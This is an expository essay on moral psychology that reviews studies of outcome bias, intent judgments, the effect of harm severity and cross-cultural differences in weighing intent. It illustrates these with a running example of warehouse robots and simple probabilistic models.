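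The argument fails for harms that care cannot prevent. If a sound bracket gives way under a light crate, charging A teaches it nothing useful and may teach it something false, such as never to use that shelf. Punishing only for results would also let off a robot that aimed at the stack and missed, even though B has good reason to discourage a second attempt. This is less of a problem in practice, because people also consider intent.

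Punishing the outcome is also a crude method when the observer can see the careless choice. B could get the same effect by penalizing A 4.8 minutes for every careless trip, whether or not it ended in a collision, and a careful robot would then receive no penalty. In the dice game, the second player saw the choice and could have based the whole response on it, which would have been a clearer lesson if teaching were a deliberate aim.

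One possible defence of punishing by outcome is that the habit developed where people usually saw results and rarely saw choices, and that it persists when the choice is visible. That would explain the behaviour in the dice game, but the game doesn't test it. Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't make the habit a good policy for B. An agent that meant well may take the punishment as an attack and retaliate, in which case punishing it does more harm than the collision did.

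### Whether forgiving an accident takes effort

Excusing an accident may take mental effort when the harm conflicts with the innocent intention. Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016) set out a model of this kind in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*. In their example, Mr Blue is on a swing with his back to Mr Red and hits him by accident. An onlooker reacts automatically to Mr Red's distress, traces it to Mr Blue and thinks badly of him. The onlooker also works out that Mr Blue only wanted to swing. To excuse him, the onlooker has to suppress the first reaction while keeping Mr Blue's innocent intention in mind.

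The other cases need no such suppression. When Mr Blue strikes Mr Red on purpose, both evaluations count against him. When he aims at Mr Red and misses, he causes no distress, so only his intention counts against him. The model therefore predicts that people who are tired, distracted or poor at inhibiting a response will judge accidents more harshly. Unlike Cushman's account, it predicts the same pattern whether people are judging wrongness or punishment.

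The Beijing students' response times fit this prediction. They took an average of 1.82 seconds to rate accidental harm, compared with 1.43 seconds when nobody meant or suffered any harm, and less than that for at least one of the two versions with harmful intent. The slower answers suggest that accidental harm was harder to judge, but they don't establish that the difficulty came from holding back an urge to condemn.

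Patil and Trémolière tested whether people who reason more, or reason better, are more forgiving. Their three studies covered 156 people in Italian laboratories and more than 2,400 Americans online. The measures included puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and questionnaires about how much people enjoy thinking. People who scored higher judged accidental harms more leniently.

Patil and Trémolière calculated a Bayes factor for each of the four kinds of story, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For accidental harm, the data were 5.15 times more probable if reasoning was related to leniency than if it was not, which they class as moderate support. For the stories with no harm, the factor was 1.15, which is inconclusive. For attempted and intentional harm, the data were about 17 and 24 times more probable if there was no relationship,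 so good reasoners were not simply more lenient in general.

These studies use data collected for other purposes. Because they are correlational, they cannot show that thinking harder makes a given person more forgiving. Patil and Trémolière also leave open whether good reasoners forgive because they represent the innocent belief more clearly or because they are better at calming their reaction to the injury.

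Distracting people while they judge could provide stronger causal evidence. Gaboriaud and colleagues mention earlier evidence that judgments may depend more on outcomes when people are under this kind of cognitive load, but they did not manipulate load in their own experiment. Tests of the related idea that people need mental effort to recognise an act as unintentional have had mixed results.

### Two claims about the default reading

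*It's no accident* (Rosset, 2008) proposes that people automatically read every action as intentional and must think further to see it as an accident. In the first study, people read sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe a deliberate act or an accident, and chose the interpretation that fit better. Those who had to answer quickly chose "intentional" more often. In the second study, people described such actions in their own words and gave intentional readings more often, even for typical accidents such as breaking a vase.

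The third study used memory as a sign of mental effort. One group judged whether 12 sentences described intentional or unintentional acts, and another judged whether they were pleasant or unpleasant. The first group remembered more of the unintentional sentences, which fits Rosset's hypothesis that judging an act unintentional takes extra processing.

*Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) did not replicate the effect of time pressure. Hurried participants were no more likely than others to call ambiguous actions intentional, and people responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions. The wording of the sentences may also affect people's judgments. Someone who knew that a fire was accidental would usually mention it, so "He set the house on fire" suggests a deliberate act even if the reader assumes nothing about human behaviour.

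Films avoid the problem of wording. In 2014, Moore and Pope showed people films of a finger strapped to a key and told them that either the person had pressed the key or a hidden pulley had pulled the finger down. The pulley had moved it every time, yet people called the movement intentional more often than not. If people need working memory to override a default assumption of intent, making them remember digits while they watch such films should increase this bias, but it has not reliably done so.

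In *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues (2025) used a similar set-up with 41 participants and varied whether the finger was bent or straight. In the first half of the experiment, participants judged 72% of bent-finger movements to be intentional, but only 25% of straight-finger movements. In the second half, they judged 63% and 29% to be intentional. Averaged over both postures, they judged slightly under half of the movements to be intentional, so they showed no general preference for "intentional".

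People were also quicker to call the bent finger's movement intentional than unintentional, and the reverse was true for the straight finger. Tidoni and colleagues conclude that people check whether a movement looks right for its goal rather than automatically assuming intent. On this view, people are most likely to misread a slip that resembles an ordinary purposeful movement.

*Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) seems to contradict Rosset's claim. It proposes that people have a "good intention prior", meaning that when an action has one good and one bad effect, they assume the agent was aiming for the good one unless they have evidence otherwise. In the first experiment, Hank diverts a train from five people towards one. Of the 60 participants who were told nothing about his reasons, 59 said he did it to save the five. Of the 54 who were told that this was his reason,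 53 said the same.

In the first experiment, Hank saved more people than he killed, which could be evidence of good intentions. Levine and colleagues therefore reversed the numbers, so that he saved one person and killed five. Participants were told nothing about his reasons, but 54 of 57 still said that he acted to save the one. Only 30% thought his action was permissible, compared with 72% in the first experiment. This suggests that people can believe an agent meant well and still judge the action impermissible.

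A third experiment suggests that the assumption appears early. Preschool children heard about a girl who puts up a gate to keep a squirrel away from five children's cookies. The squirrel then goes to eat another child's cookie instead. When the story gave no reason for her action, 33 of 50 children said that she had not made that child sad on purpose. When the story gave the bad effect as her reason, only 5 of 36 said this.

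However, the adults had to choose between two answers, one of which was always a good intention, so they could not say that Hank wanted both effects or pulled the lever by mistake. Levine and colleagues also note that most of the children came from stable, non-violent homes, and that people who often encounter deliberate harm might assume something different.

Both claims could be true, because Rosset's is about whether the agent meant to perform the action at all and Levine and colleagues' is about which of its effects the agent was trying to bring about. An observer with both defaults who saw A turn into B's aisle would assume that A meant to turn and was heading for the loading bay beyond the stack. The observer would then treat the collision as a side effect. That interpretation would be wrong if the brake had failed, but it wouldn't attribute hostility to A.

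The combination is more dangerous when the observer can see no good effect. If B already takes A's turn to be deliberate but doesn't know that the aisle leads to the loading bay, the fallen crates are the only result it can use to explain the turn. The sentence about the house fire has the same gap, since the fire is the only result it mentions. To presume that A meant well, B needs some good aim to attribute to it, so B is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack if it knows what errand A was on.

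An experiment to distinguish the two claims would have to ask about the movement and the aim separately. Suppose people watch a film in which a man's elbow presses a lever and a sprinkler soaks a colleague's papers. The film leaves it unclear whether he pushed the lever or lost his balance. In half of the versions, the water also puts out a small bin fire, which would have done less damage than the water. Some viewers have to answer quickly, and others can take their time. The experimenter asks whether the man meant to press the lever and, if so, what he was trying to do. Viewers answer the second question in their own words.

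If Rosset is right, hurried viewers will say more often that he meant to press the lever, whether or not there was a fire. Comparing the two films on this question alone would not be enough, because a fire gives him a reason to press the lever and should make a deliberate push more likely. If Levine and colleagues are right, viewers who saw the fire and think he pressed the lever on purpose will mostly say that he wanted to put the fire out, even though the water did more harm than good. The film without a fire would show what purpose people infer when pressing the lever had no good effect. They might invent a harmless one, such as testing the sprinkler, or decide that he wanted to ruin the papers.

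## Whether worse harm makes an act look more intentional

Suppose robot A clips B's stack and one crate falls, and on another day an identical clip brings down forty. An onlooker may blame A more when forty crates fall, or may become surer that A meant to hit the stack. An onlooker who already thinks A meant it may also overestimate the damage. These three effects are easy to confuse. Psychologists have good evidence that greater damage increases blame and that belief in intent inflates estimates of damage. They have much less evidence that greater damage makes an act look more intentional, which is the effect that would lead B to mistake an accident for an attack.

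### Blame and punishment rise with the damage

Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, cite experiments by Cushman and by Alicke in which identical reckless acts drew harsher blame and punishment when the harm was severe than when it was minor. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* gives a rough idea of the effect's size, though it compares a harmful outcome with a neutral one, not a severe harm with a mild one. Moral judgments averaged 3.27 after a harmful outcome and 2.49 after a neutral one, a gap of 0.53 standard deviations (*d* = 0.53). Whether the agent had acted intentionally made about three times as much difference (*d* = 1.68).

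Some of the effect may come from sympathy for the victim. In a mock-jury study by Bornstein, people read a summary of a personal-injury case in which the severity of the injury varied but the evidence of liability did not. Badly hurt plaintiffs won more often, but only to the extent that the injury made jurors more sympathetic to the plaintiff or less sympathetic to the defendant. In a second study, jurors could not award damages, and severity had no effect. Jurors in the first study may have found the defendant liable partly because that was the only way to get the injured person some money.

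Kneer and Skoczeń (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, studied what people come to believe about the agent. In their main story, a strawberry farmer, Ms. Russel, houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She has paid for flood protection since then, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. The river stays low in one ending, while in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

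Each of 169 Americans read one ending. Those who read about the flood blamed Ms. Russel more (*d* = 0.70) and wanted her punished much more (*d* = 1.18). They also thought a flood had been more likely, and agreed more strongly that she was, and should have been, aware of a substantial risk. The outcome therefore changed how they saw her state of mind, although Kneer and Skoczeń did not ask them whether she meant any harm.

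A statistical analysis suggested that the flood raised blame almost entirely by changing how good participants thought her reasons were for expecting no flood and how negligent they thought she had been. Similar judgments accounted for only about a third of the effect on punishment. People seem to have punished her largely for the deaths themselves, as players in the trembling-hand game punished unlucky rolls. The analysis relies on correlations between answers that participants gave in a fixed order, so it can't prove that one judgment caused the next.

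### Evidence that severity affects judgments of intent

The best-known evidence comes from professional judges. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, gave Knobe's story about the chairman to 36 French judges, who showed the Knobe effect at least as strongly as Knobe's original participants in a Manhattan park. They then tested 32 other judges, who averaged about 16 years' experience, using a story in which every outcome was bad.

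In the new story, the mayor of a beach town learns that a highway connection would make traffic more efficient but harm the environment. In the mild version, construction will disturb the animals in the area for a time before everything goes back to normal. In the severe version, the animals will die and things will not go back to normal. In both, the mayor replies, "I don't care at all about the environment", and builds the road.

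On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges rated how much they agreed that the mayor had intentionally harmed the environment. The average was 3.33 for the mild version and 5.18 for the severe one (*d* = 1.06). With so few judges, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.1 points. Blame rose by a similar amount.

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde argue that this effect of severity is harder to defend than the Knobe effect. A lawyer could hold that foreseeing a bad result is enough to make it intentional, and some have proposed changing the law to say so. But if severity matters too, whether someone broke a vase intentionally depends partly on what the vase was worth. To allow for this, the law would have to specify how much harm each guilty state of mind requires.

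*Not as Bad as Painted* (Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues, 2020) offered a less troubling explanation. If the animals are only disturbed and everything returns to normal, some readers may think the environment was not harmed, and nobody can intentionally cause a harm that did not happen. The judges might then have been comparing harm with no harm.

They ran the story again in Germany with 80 law students and 80 people without legal training. The law students' ratings rose from 4.20 to 4.95 (*d* = 0.40), which was not significant on a two-sided test (p = .078). Five students in the mild condition had denied intent because they saw no harm, and leaving them out reduced *d* to about 0.25. With so small a sample, that reduction only weakly supports the explanation. The explanation also accounts for little of the rise among people without legal training, from 4.48 to 6.00 (*d* = 0.98). Only one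 of them had denied intent for that reason, and leaving that person out made no substantial difference.

Prochownik and colleagues then wrote four stories, each with a mild and a severe version that both described a clear harm. In one story, a chief physician decides to test a new medication, and the patients lose either 10% of their hearing or all of it. The 194 law students and 200 other participants rated the severe harms as worse than the mild ones, but neither group rated them as reliably more intentional.

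This result counts against a general severity effect, but the test was not strong. On a 7-point scale, the law students rated the mild harms at 5.44 and the severe ones at 5.75, while the other participants rated them at 5.54 and 5.97. For the new environmental story, the law students even rated the mild version as more harmful. Participants also had to imagine that they were judges, which may have made them more careful. Prochownik and colleagues accept that a larger difference in severity might still produce an effect.

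Other work supports this. In *Are Bad People More Culpable*, Strohmaier and Kneer report five experiments with 1,446 participants about directors who cause a harmful side effect. Both lay people and legal professionals judged morally bad directors to have acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than good ones, but the severity of the harm had "limited and inconsistent" effects. In *Outcome-Based Evaluations of Social Interaction Valence in a Contingent Response Context*, people watched animated shapes and rated whether a hexagon meant to affect a square. The rating was 5.50 when the hexagon faced the square and 3.51 when it did not. The outcome made no reliable difference, and the data were over five times more probable if it had no effect than if it had one.

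Worse harm has made an act look more intentional to French judges and German lay people, and more weakly to law students, but these results all come from the same story about a highway. It is not yet clear whether the effect holds for harm in general.

### Belief in intent makes the same harm look bigger

Conversely, *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (Ames and Fiske, 2013) found that people saw intended harms as worse than identical unintended ones. In one experiment, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment lowered his employees' pay. Those told he had done it on purpose rated the harm 39% higher than those told it was an accident.

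A reader could defend that difference, because employees whose boss cuts their pay on purpose suffer an insult as well as a loss. The result of the other experiment is harder to defend, because participants were estimating the sum of a list of prices, which an insult cannot change. The 55 participants read about a water shortage, briefly saw an itemised list of the damage, and estimated the total, which was $2,862. People who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose gave an average of $5,120, and the comparison group gave $2,753.

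According to Scientific American, the comparison group read about an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes a drought. If it was a drought, the gap reflects the presence of a human culprit as well as his intent. The overestimates persisted when participants had an incentive to be accurate, and Ames and Fiske found that the desire to blame someone statistically accounted for the whole effect.

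Legal training does not remove the tendency to judge intentional harm as more severe than accidental harm. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020) tested 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 other people in Colombia and Argentina. Each participant read 12 stories of intentional harm and 12 of accidental harm. Across participants, the two sets covered the same injuries, deaths and property damage. All three groups rated the intentional harms as more severe, and the overall effect was large (η² = 0.51, where 1 would mean that intent explained all the variation).

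Baez and colleagues describe the judges and attorneys as less biased because they gave accidental harms lower punishment and severity ratings than the other participants did. But the groups rated intentional harms about equally, so the gap between ratings of intentional and accidental harm was wider among the judges and attorneys. That wider gap may not be an error, because participants rated how harmful the *action* was, and a lawyer might reasonably count the distress of having been attacked as part of the harm.

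Studies in other settings have found similar results. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, participants rated the harm at 4.49 on average when they learned that the person's intent was negative, 2.99 when they learned nothing about intent, and 2.32 when they learned it was positive. Scientific American describes a study in which people read about a nurse who cuts off the food supply of Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. They credited Ann with more mental faculties if the nurse had done it on purpose.

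If an observer also treats severity as evidence of intent, the two tendencies can reinforce each other. In the earlier Boltzmann example, where evidence of hostility grows as exp(βH), B assigned hostility a probability of 69% after a harm of size 3. Suppose B now suspects an attack and, like the readers of the story about the chief executive, inflates the harm by 39%, to 4.17. The same calculation then gives a probability of 88%, although B has learned nothing new. B can avoid this by measuring the damage before considering who caused it or why.

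### When the size of a harm is real evidence

Treating severity as evidence of intent is sometimes correct. It depends on what the agent could foresee and control when it acted.

Suppose A can see how many crates are in the stack before it chooses a route. As in the Boltzmann model, a larger harm is then stronger evidence that A does not care about B. The earlier rule for when A drives into a narrow gap makes this exact, because it sets an upper limit on w, the weight that A gives to B's loss:

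$$w < \frac{s}{\hat{p} \cdot L}$$

Here s is the time A saves, p̂ is A's estimate of the chance of a collision, and L is B's loss. If A saves two minutes and is 99% sure of a collision, we can conclude only that w is below 0.34 when B loses 6 minutes, but that it is below 0.0034 when B loses 600.

This limit never falls below zero, however large L becomes, and only a negative weight would mean that A wanted the harm. Severe harm can therefore be strong evidence that A was indifferent to B's loss but only weak evidence that A wanted it. In the Boltzmann version with β = 1, a wholly indifferent robot takes the two-minute shortcut 88% of the time, whatever the loss to B. A robot that wants the harm takes it at most 100% of the time. If 10% of robots want the harm and the rest are indifferent, even a catastrophic collision raises the probability that the robot wanted it from 10% to at most about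 11%.

Visible stakes also matter when the fault is a failure to check. The robot that gave B's loss a weight of 0.1 had no reason to measure the gap when the stack took 60 minutes to rebuild. If the stack would take 600 minutes, measuring saves that robot an average of 1.74 minutes and takes half a minute, so it should measure. Failing to measure is therefore better evidence of a low weight when the stack is slow to rebuild than when it is quick to rebuild.

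None of this applies to the worn brake, since its failures do not depend on the stakes. It also does not apply if the stakes were hidden, for instance because one plain crate held laboratory glass. The damage then depends on something A neither chose nor knew about, so B should judge A's intent as it would after a collision that did little damage.

In the flood story, an observer who does not know how risky the site was can learn about the risk from the flood. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood is either 1% or 10%, and the observer thinks both equally likely. The observer's estimate of the risk is then 5.5%. After a flood, the observer should give the higher figure a 91% probability, which raises the estimate to 9.2%. But the flood does not change what Ms. Russel had reason to believe beforehand.

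Kneer and Skoczeń argue that most of the outcome effects are errors by people's own standards. They showed 84 people both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each. About 80% rated the chance of a flood the same for both farmers, to within five percentage points, and a similar share judged them equally negligent and reckless. More than 60% blamed them equally, but only 49% gave them equal punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń reason that people would have rated the two farmers differently if they thought the outcome should affect these judgments. They make an exception for punishment, where people seem to endorse the difference.

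This is good evidence about negligence and recklessness, but weaker evidence about risk. A reader who sees a flood at one of two otherwise identical farms should raise their estimate of the risk at both by the same amount. Equal risk ratings could therefore equally mean that readers learned sensibly from the flood or that the comparison removed a bias.

Kneer and Skoczeń also looked for ways to reduce the effects. Asking 175 people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome made no statistically reliable difference. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand worked best. B could do the equivalent by looking up how often robots hit stacks in that aisle, instead of estimating it from the wreckage.

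The experiments can now be sorted by what their stories leave for severity to show:

| Experiment | What the agent knew and controlled | What a worse outcome could show | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde | Foresaw the harm and said he did not care | Indifference, which he had already declared | Judged the worse harm more intentional |
| Four new stories, Prochownik and colleagues | Made a decision with a harmful side effect | At most, little concern for the victims | Showed no reliable difference in intent |
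| Flood, Kneer and Skoczeń | Expected no flood and could not control the weather | A higher risk than the reader had assumed | Judged her more negligent and more reckless |
| Trembling-hand game | Chose the die but not how it landed | Nothing, since the choice was visible | Punished unlucky rolls |

The highway story looks most like an error. Readers know what the mayor foresaw and that he claims not to care, so they cannot learn much more about his aims from what happens to the animals. But they may suspect him of exaggerating when he says he doesn't care about a brief disturbance, and believe him when he goes ahead knowing that the animals will die. That would justify a firmer judgment that he is indifferent, but not that he wanted the animals dead. Whether it justifies saying he harmed them "intentionally" depends on whether the word covers foreseen side effects. Prochownik and colleagues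 point out that German criminal law has forms of intent that do.

These experiments don't test the case in which severity would be most informative, where an agent with unknown motives makes a choice knowing how much harm it could do. They also don't measure judgments of intent after a purely mechanical accident. An experimenter could cover both cases with a story about a van that hits a market stall selling either cardboard boxes or antique china. In half of the versions the brakes fail, and in the other half the driver takes a short cut past the stall. The china should affect readers' view of the driver only in the versions with the short cut.

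### How a trained model could acquire the same pattern

These experiments all tested people rather than trained models, so the following mechanisms are predictions. Suppose B's opponent model is a neural network whose only feedback in training is the time B loses, with no labels for whether a collision was accidental or deliberate.

The network may never separate how likely A is to do harm from how bad the harm would be. Suppose B needs 5 minutes to guard its stack, and A has a 10% chance of hitting it again. If a collision would delay B by 20 minutes, the expected loss is 2 minutes and guarding isn't worthwhile. If it would delay B by 120 minutes, the expected loss is 12 minutes and B should guard. A network trained on lost time can learn this rule without representing A's motives. An engineer who read its tendency to guard as a measure of suspicion would wrongly conclude that worse accidents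 convince B that A is hostile, when B is only guarding against a larger expected loss.

A real error can arise if training gives costly events more weight. Suppose the network estimates how often friendly robots collide, and training counts each collision L times and each clean trip once. If the true rate is p, the best-fitting estimate under this weighting is

$$q = \frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)}$$

With a true rate of 5%, the network's estimate is 14% if L is 3 and 34% if L is 10. Friendly robots would seem far more dangerous than they are, especially where accidents do more harm. This resembles people's inflated estimates of flood risk, although the cause in people may be quite different.

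The network could also learn a rule that was correct in training and apply it where it is wrong. Suppose attackers always choose stacks that take an hour to rebuild, while only half of slips hit such stacks. If training contains 100 attacks and 100 slips, two-thirds of the collisions with these stacks are attacks. If B then moves to a warehouse with 10 attacks for every 100 slips, only 17% of these collisions are attacks, but the network will treat the figure as 67% until B retrains it.

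An experimenter could find out which of these had happened by keeping the cause of the collisions fixed, varying only how much they harm B, and recording both the network's forecast of A's next move and B's response. If the amount of harm changes only the response, B may be protecting something valuable. If it also changes the forecast, even though A's slips don't depend on the amount of harm, the network is using how badly B was harmed as evidence about A.

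## How the weight of intent varies across cultures

Psychologists have studied judgments of accidents mostly in large industrialised societies, where people usually blame someone less for an accident than for a deliberate harm. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people elsewhere do the same. People in all ten societies they studied gave some weight to an agent's reasons, but in two of them intent made no reliable overall difference to their judgments.

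### The same stories in ten societies

The 322 participants came from ten societies. Two were Western, Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa in rural Ukraine. The other eight were small-scale and included hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners. They were the Hadza, Himba, Karo Batak, Martu, Shuar, Sursurunga and Tsimane, and the people of the Fijian island of Yasawa.

Each person heard four stories, in which a man struck someone, took another person's bag, poisoned the village's water or ate a food that local people reject. In some versions he acted on purpose. In others he acted by accident, either through a slip, such as tripping and hitting someone, or through a mistaken belief, such as thinking the bag was his own. Two further versions left out his intention but gave him either a motive, such as seeing expensive things in the bag, or a reason not to act, such as seeing that the bag held nothing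 of value.

Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment the person who did it deserved and how it would affect that person's reputation. The three ratings were correlated, so Barrett and colleagues analysed them together. They also combined the intentional and motivated versions as "high intent" and the other two as "low intent", because the two contrasts had similar effects. The low-intent results therefore cover more than accidents.

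Across the ten societies, high intent made the odds of a rating one step harsher 5 times as high. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for the food case. The societies differed most in how much intent mattered for theft, and hardly at all for the food case.

Intent made the most difference in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it made no reliable overall difference among the Himba or on Yasawa. Among the Hadza, intent also made little or no difference for theft and poisoning, the offences that participants thought hurt the victim most. Yasawa was the only society where intent had no detectable effect for any of the four offences.

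Some of these null results come from small samples. Yasawa had 66 participants, and the other nine societies averaged 28. Comparing responses to one offence in one of those nine societies leaves about 14 people on each side, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Societies also vary less in the statistical model than the extremes suggest. High intent would still multiply the odds of a harsher rating by about 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average, compared with about 8 in a society one standard deviation above it.

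### Excuses that still counted

In a second set of stories, a man hits someone on purpose, but in circumstances that might excuse him. He might be defending himself, or the other person might be blocking his way to a bucket he needs to put out a fire. He might have a history of mental illness, or wrongly believe he is breaking up a real fight. In the last version, he thinks that hitting a weak person to toughen him up is praiseworthy. The Himba did not judge these stories, so the results cover nine societies (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020, *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*).

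Self-defence and the fire reduced blame in every society, even on Yasawa, and often to about neutral. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa thought the man who defended himself deserved praise. The mistake about the fight and the history of mental illness largely excused the act in those two places, but not at all on Yasawa. Sincerely holding different moral beliefs did not reduce blame in any society.

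Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, take these results as evidence that no society in the sample ignores mental states. But a bystander could check both of the excuses that worked everywhere. A rule that lets people hit an attacker, or someone blocking the way to a fire, need not mention anyone's thoughts. The excuses that worked only in some places depend more on the man's state of mind. Robot A's false inventory entry is an excuse of that kind, unless somebody can inspect the inventory.

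### Sperber's objection

Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, argued in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that the numbers from different societies may not be comparable. He doubted that "bad person", "on purpose" and "punishment" mean nearly the same thing everywhere. The theft story is also set among strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Earlier fieldwork had found that Yasawans consider stealing from expensive tourist resorts more acceptable than stealing from fellow villagers. Sperber also noticed that Yasawans had given every offence about the same mild rating, and suggested they might have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale.

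In the comments on Cognition and Culture, Barrett accepted that differences in interpretation might explain "some, much, or all" of the variation. He defended collecting comparable data first and explaining them later. Experienced ethnographers had helped design the stories, and the team had checked the translations by translating them back. He also argued that people were making moral judgments, because those who called an act very bad also wanted the man punished and expected his reputation to suffer.

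That last argument doesn't rebut the point about Yasawa, since someone who always points to the middle of the scale also gives matching answers to all three questions. The second set of stories is better evidence against Sperber's suggestion, because the Yasawans rated some acts in those stories more leniently than others. His wider objection still applies to any exact comparison between societies. A difference in ratings might come from how people understood the story, what they thought the man owed a stranger, or how they used the scale.

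### Norms against discussing other minds

Ethnographers have described norms of "mental opacity" in the part of the Pacific that includes Yasawa, under which people treat others' thoughts as unknowable and consider it improper to speculate about them. In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019) tested whether such norms could explain the Yasawan results.

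They compared 151 Yasawans with 561 North Americans and 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India as indentured labourers. Indo-Fijians live under the same government as Yasawans and also rely heavily on relatives, but they have no opacity norm. The stories crossed intent with outcome, so they included failed attempts as well as accidents. Participants rated each act from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good). The table shows how their ratings of two kinds of act differed from their ratings of accidents:

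| | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | 0.20 better | 0.85 worse | 0.50 worse |
| Intentional violation | 0.29 worse | 1.36 worse | 0.66 worse |

Only the Yasawans judged an accident more harshly than a failed attempt. The Indo-Fijians did not, so a general emphasis on family and community is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the Yasawans rated intentional violations as worse than accidents, so intent matters to them in at least some cases, despite the earlier finding of no effect. They also rated harmless acts 0.81 points better than accidents, so they were not always choosing the middle of the scale.

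The participants also rated whether each act was deliberate. Although the stories described what the person knew or wanted, Yasawans placed accidents almost exactly halfway between "on purpose" and "by accident". The other two groups rated the same acts more than a point closer to "by accident". Yasawans may therefore have judged accidents more harshly partly because they doubted that the acts were accidental. McNamara and colleagues mention that beliefs about sorcery on Yasawa link even uncontrollable events to people's hidden intentions.

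In a second study, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God (or, for some Yasawans, ancestor spirits) would want or not want before judging each story. After listing thoughts, Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than after listing actions, and nearly a point more deserving of punishment. The Canadians' judgments did not reliably change.

McNamara and colleagues conclude that opacity norms make thoughts less prominent when Yasawans judge behaviour. But the exercise also included a question about whether God could punish people for their thoughts, which may have suggested that bad intentions deserve punishment. The exercise led Yasawans to condemn bad intentions more, with no sign that it made them more lenient towards accidents.

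### Close kinship

Curtin and colleagues proposed a broader cause, which they call kinship intensity. A society scores high if, for example, people live in extended families, belong to clans and often marry their cousins.

One of their arguments is that where everybody knows everyone else's relatives and obligations, these may predict behaviour so well that guessing at private motives adds little. Another concerns peace between clans. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, his own clan will be sure it was an accident and the victim's clan will be sure it was murder. With no impartial judge, both sides may prefer a rule that considers only the death.

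They tested the idea on the ratings from the ten societies, using scores of each society's kinship practices from coders who did not know the hypothesis. Intent mattered less where kinship was more intense. For each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity, the effect of intent on severity fell by 0.53 standard deviations for theft, 0.30 for physical harm and 0.22 for poisoning.

The pattern fits the theory, but kinship intensity has only ten values in these data, one for each society. Anything else that separates Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa from the other eight, such as access to courts, could produce a similar result. The main model also did not account for other differences in how societies respond to intent, so the link is probably less certain than the results suggest. Curtin and colleagues had no data to test a related prediction, that people in societies with intense kinship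 give even less weight to the intentions of strangers.

### Paying for harm whatever the intention

Under strict liability, a person is held responsible for a harm whether or not they intended it. Curtin and colleagues looked for such rules in ethnographies of 146 societies and found enough evidence to classify 38. The rule was clearly present in 16 of these and absent in 12, and the evidence was mixed for the other 10. Three-quarters of the cases they found concerned deaths, so the count is weak evidence about smaller harms. Strict liability was somewhat more common where kinship was intense, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish a link.

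People may still consider intent even when their rules require payment for accidental killings. Among the Suku of the Congo, a killer's family owed two slaves whether the death was planned or accidental. The Northern Paiute of the western United States also demanded payment for accidental killings, and Curtin and colleagues count them as a clear case of strict liability. But a Paiute family was more likely to accept payment after an accident than after a murder, so intent affected whether payment settled the dispute.

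American law makes a similar division. Barrett and Saxe point out that compensatory damages repay the victim without implying bad intent. Courts award punitive damages to express outrage, and only when the defendant showed at least reckless indifference. Americans without legal training also feel that accident victims should be compensated whatever anyone intended, and they tend to disregard intent when judging someone who breaks a speed limit.

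Barrett and Saxe use such cases to argue that context matters more than culture. They cite the ten-society study, which found that societies differed about twice as much across offences as they did in the effect of intent. But the differences across offences were in how harshly each society judged each offence overall, whatever the man intended. A more relevant measure is how much the effect of intent varied with the combination of society and offence. That variation was about as large as the general difference between societies, so the data support a role for both context and culture.

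### Three reasons intent might carry little weight

People who judge accidental and deliberate harms alike may not be inferring intent. Or they may infer it but consider it irrelevant to the judgment, or consider it relevant but distrust what they can learn about it.

The idea that some people cannot infer intent has the weakest support. Yasawans rated failed attempts and intentional violations as more deliberate than accidents, and a short exercise changed how much bad intentions mattered to them. They may still think about intentions less often than North Americans do. Curtin and colleagues argue that the exercise would probably have had no effect if Yasawans had already been considering intentions and deliberately leaving them out of their judgments.

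There is good evidence that people who understand intent set it aside for particular offences. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe the belief in Madagascar that incest brings disaster even if the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community must then repair the damage. Yet the same people distinguish sharply between accident and intent in other cases. According to Barrett and Saxe, someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident apologises and replaces it, but someone who breaks it on purpose faces a village assembly and punitive damages.

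Evidence from Yasawa and from the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea supports the distrust explanation. In legal disputes, Ku Waru speakers say that only God can know why a person committed an offence. According to Barrett and Saxe, the anthropologist Rumsey thinks they say this to warn one another against believing what people claim about their own motives. Ku Waru parents and children also mention lying and deceit much more often than comparable North American families do.

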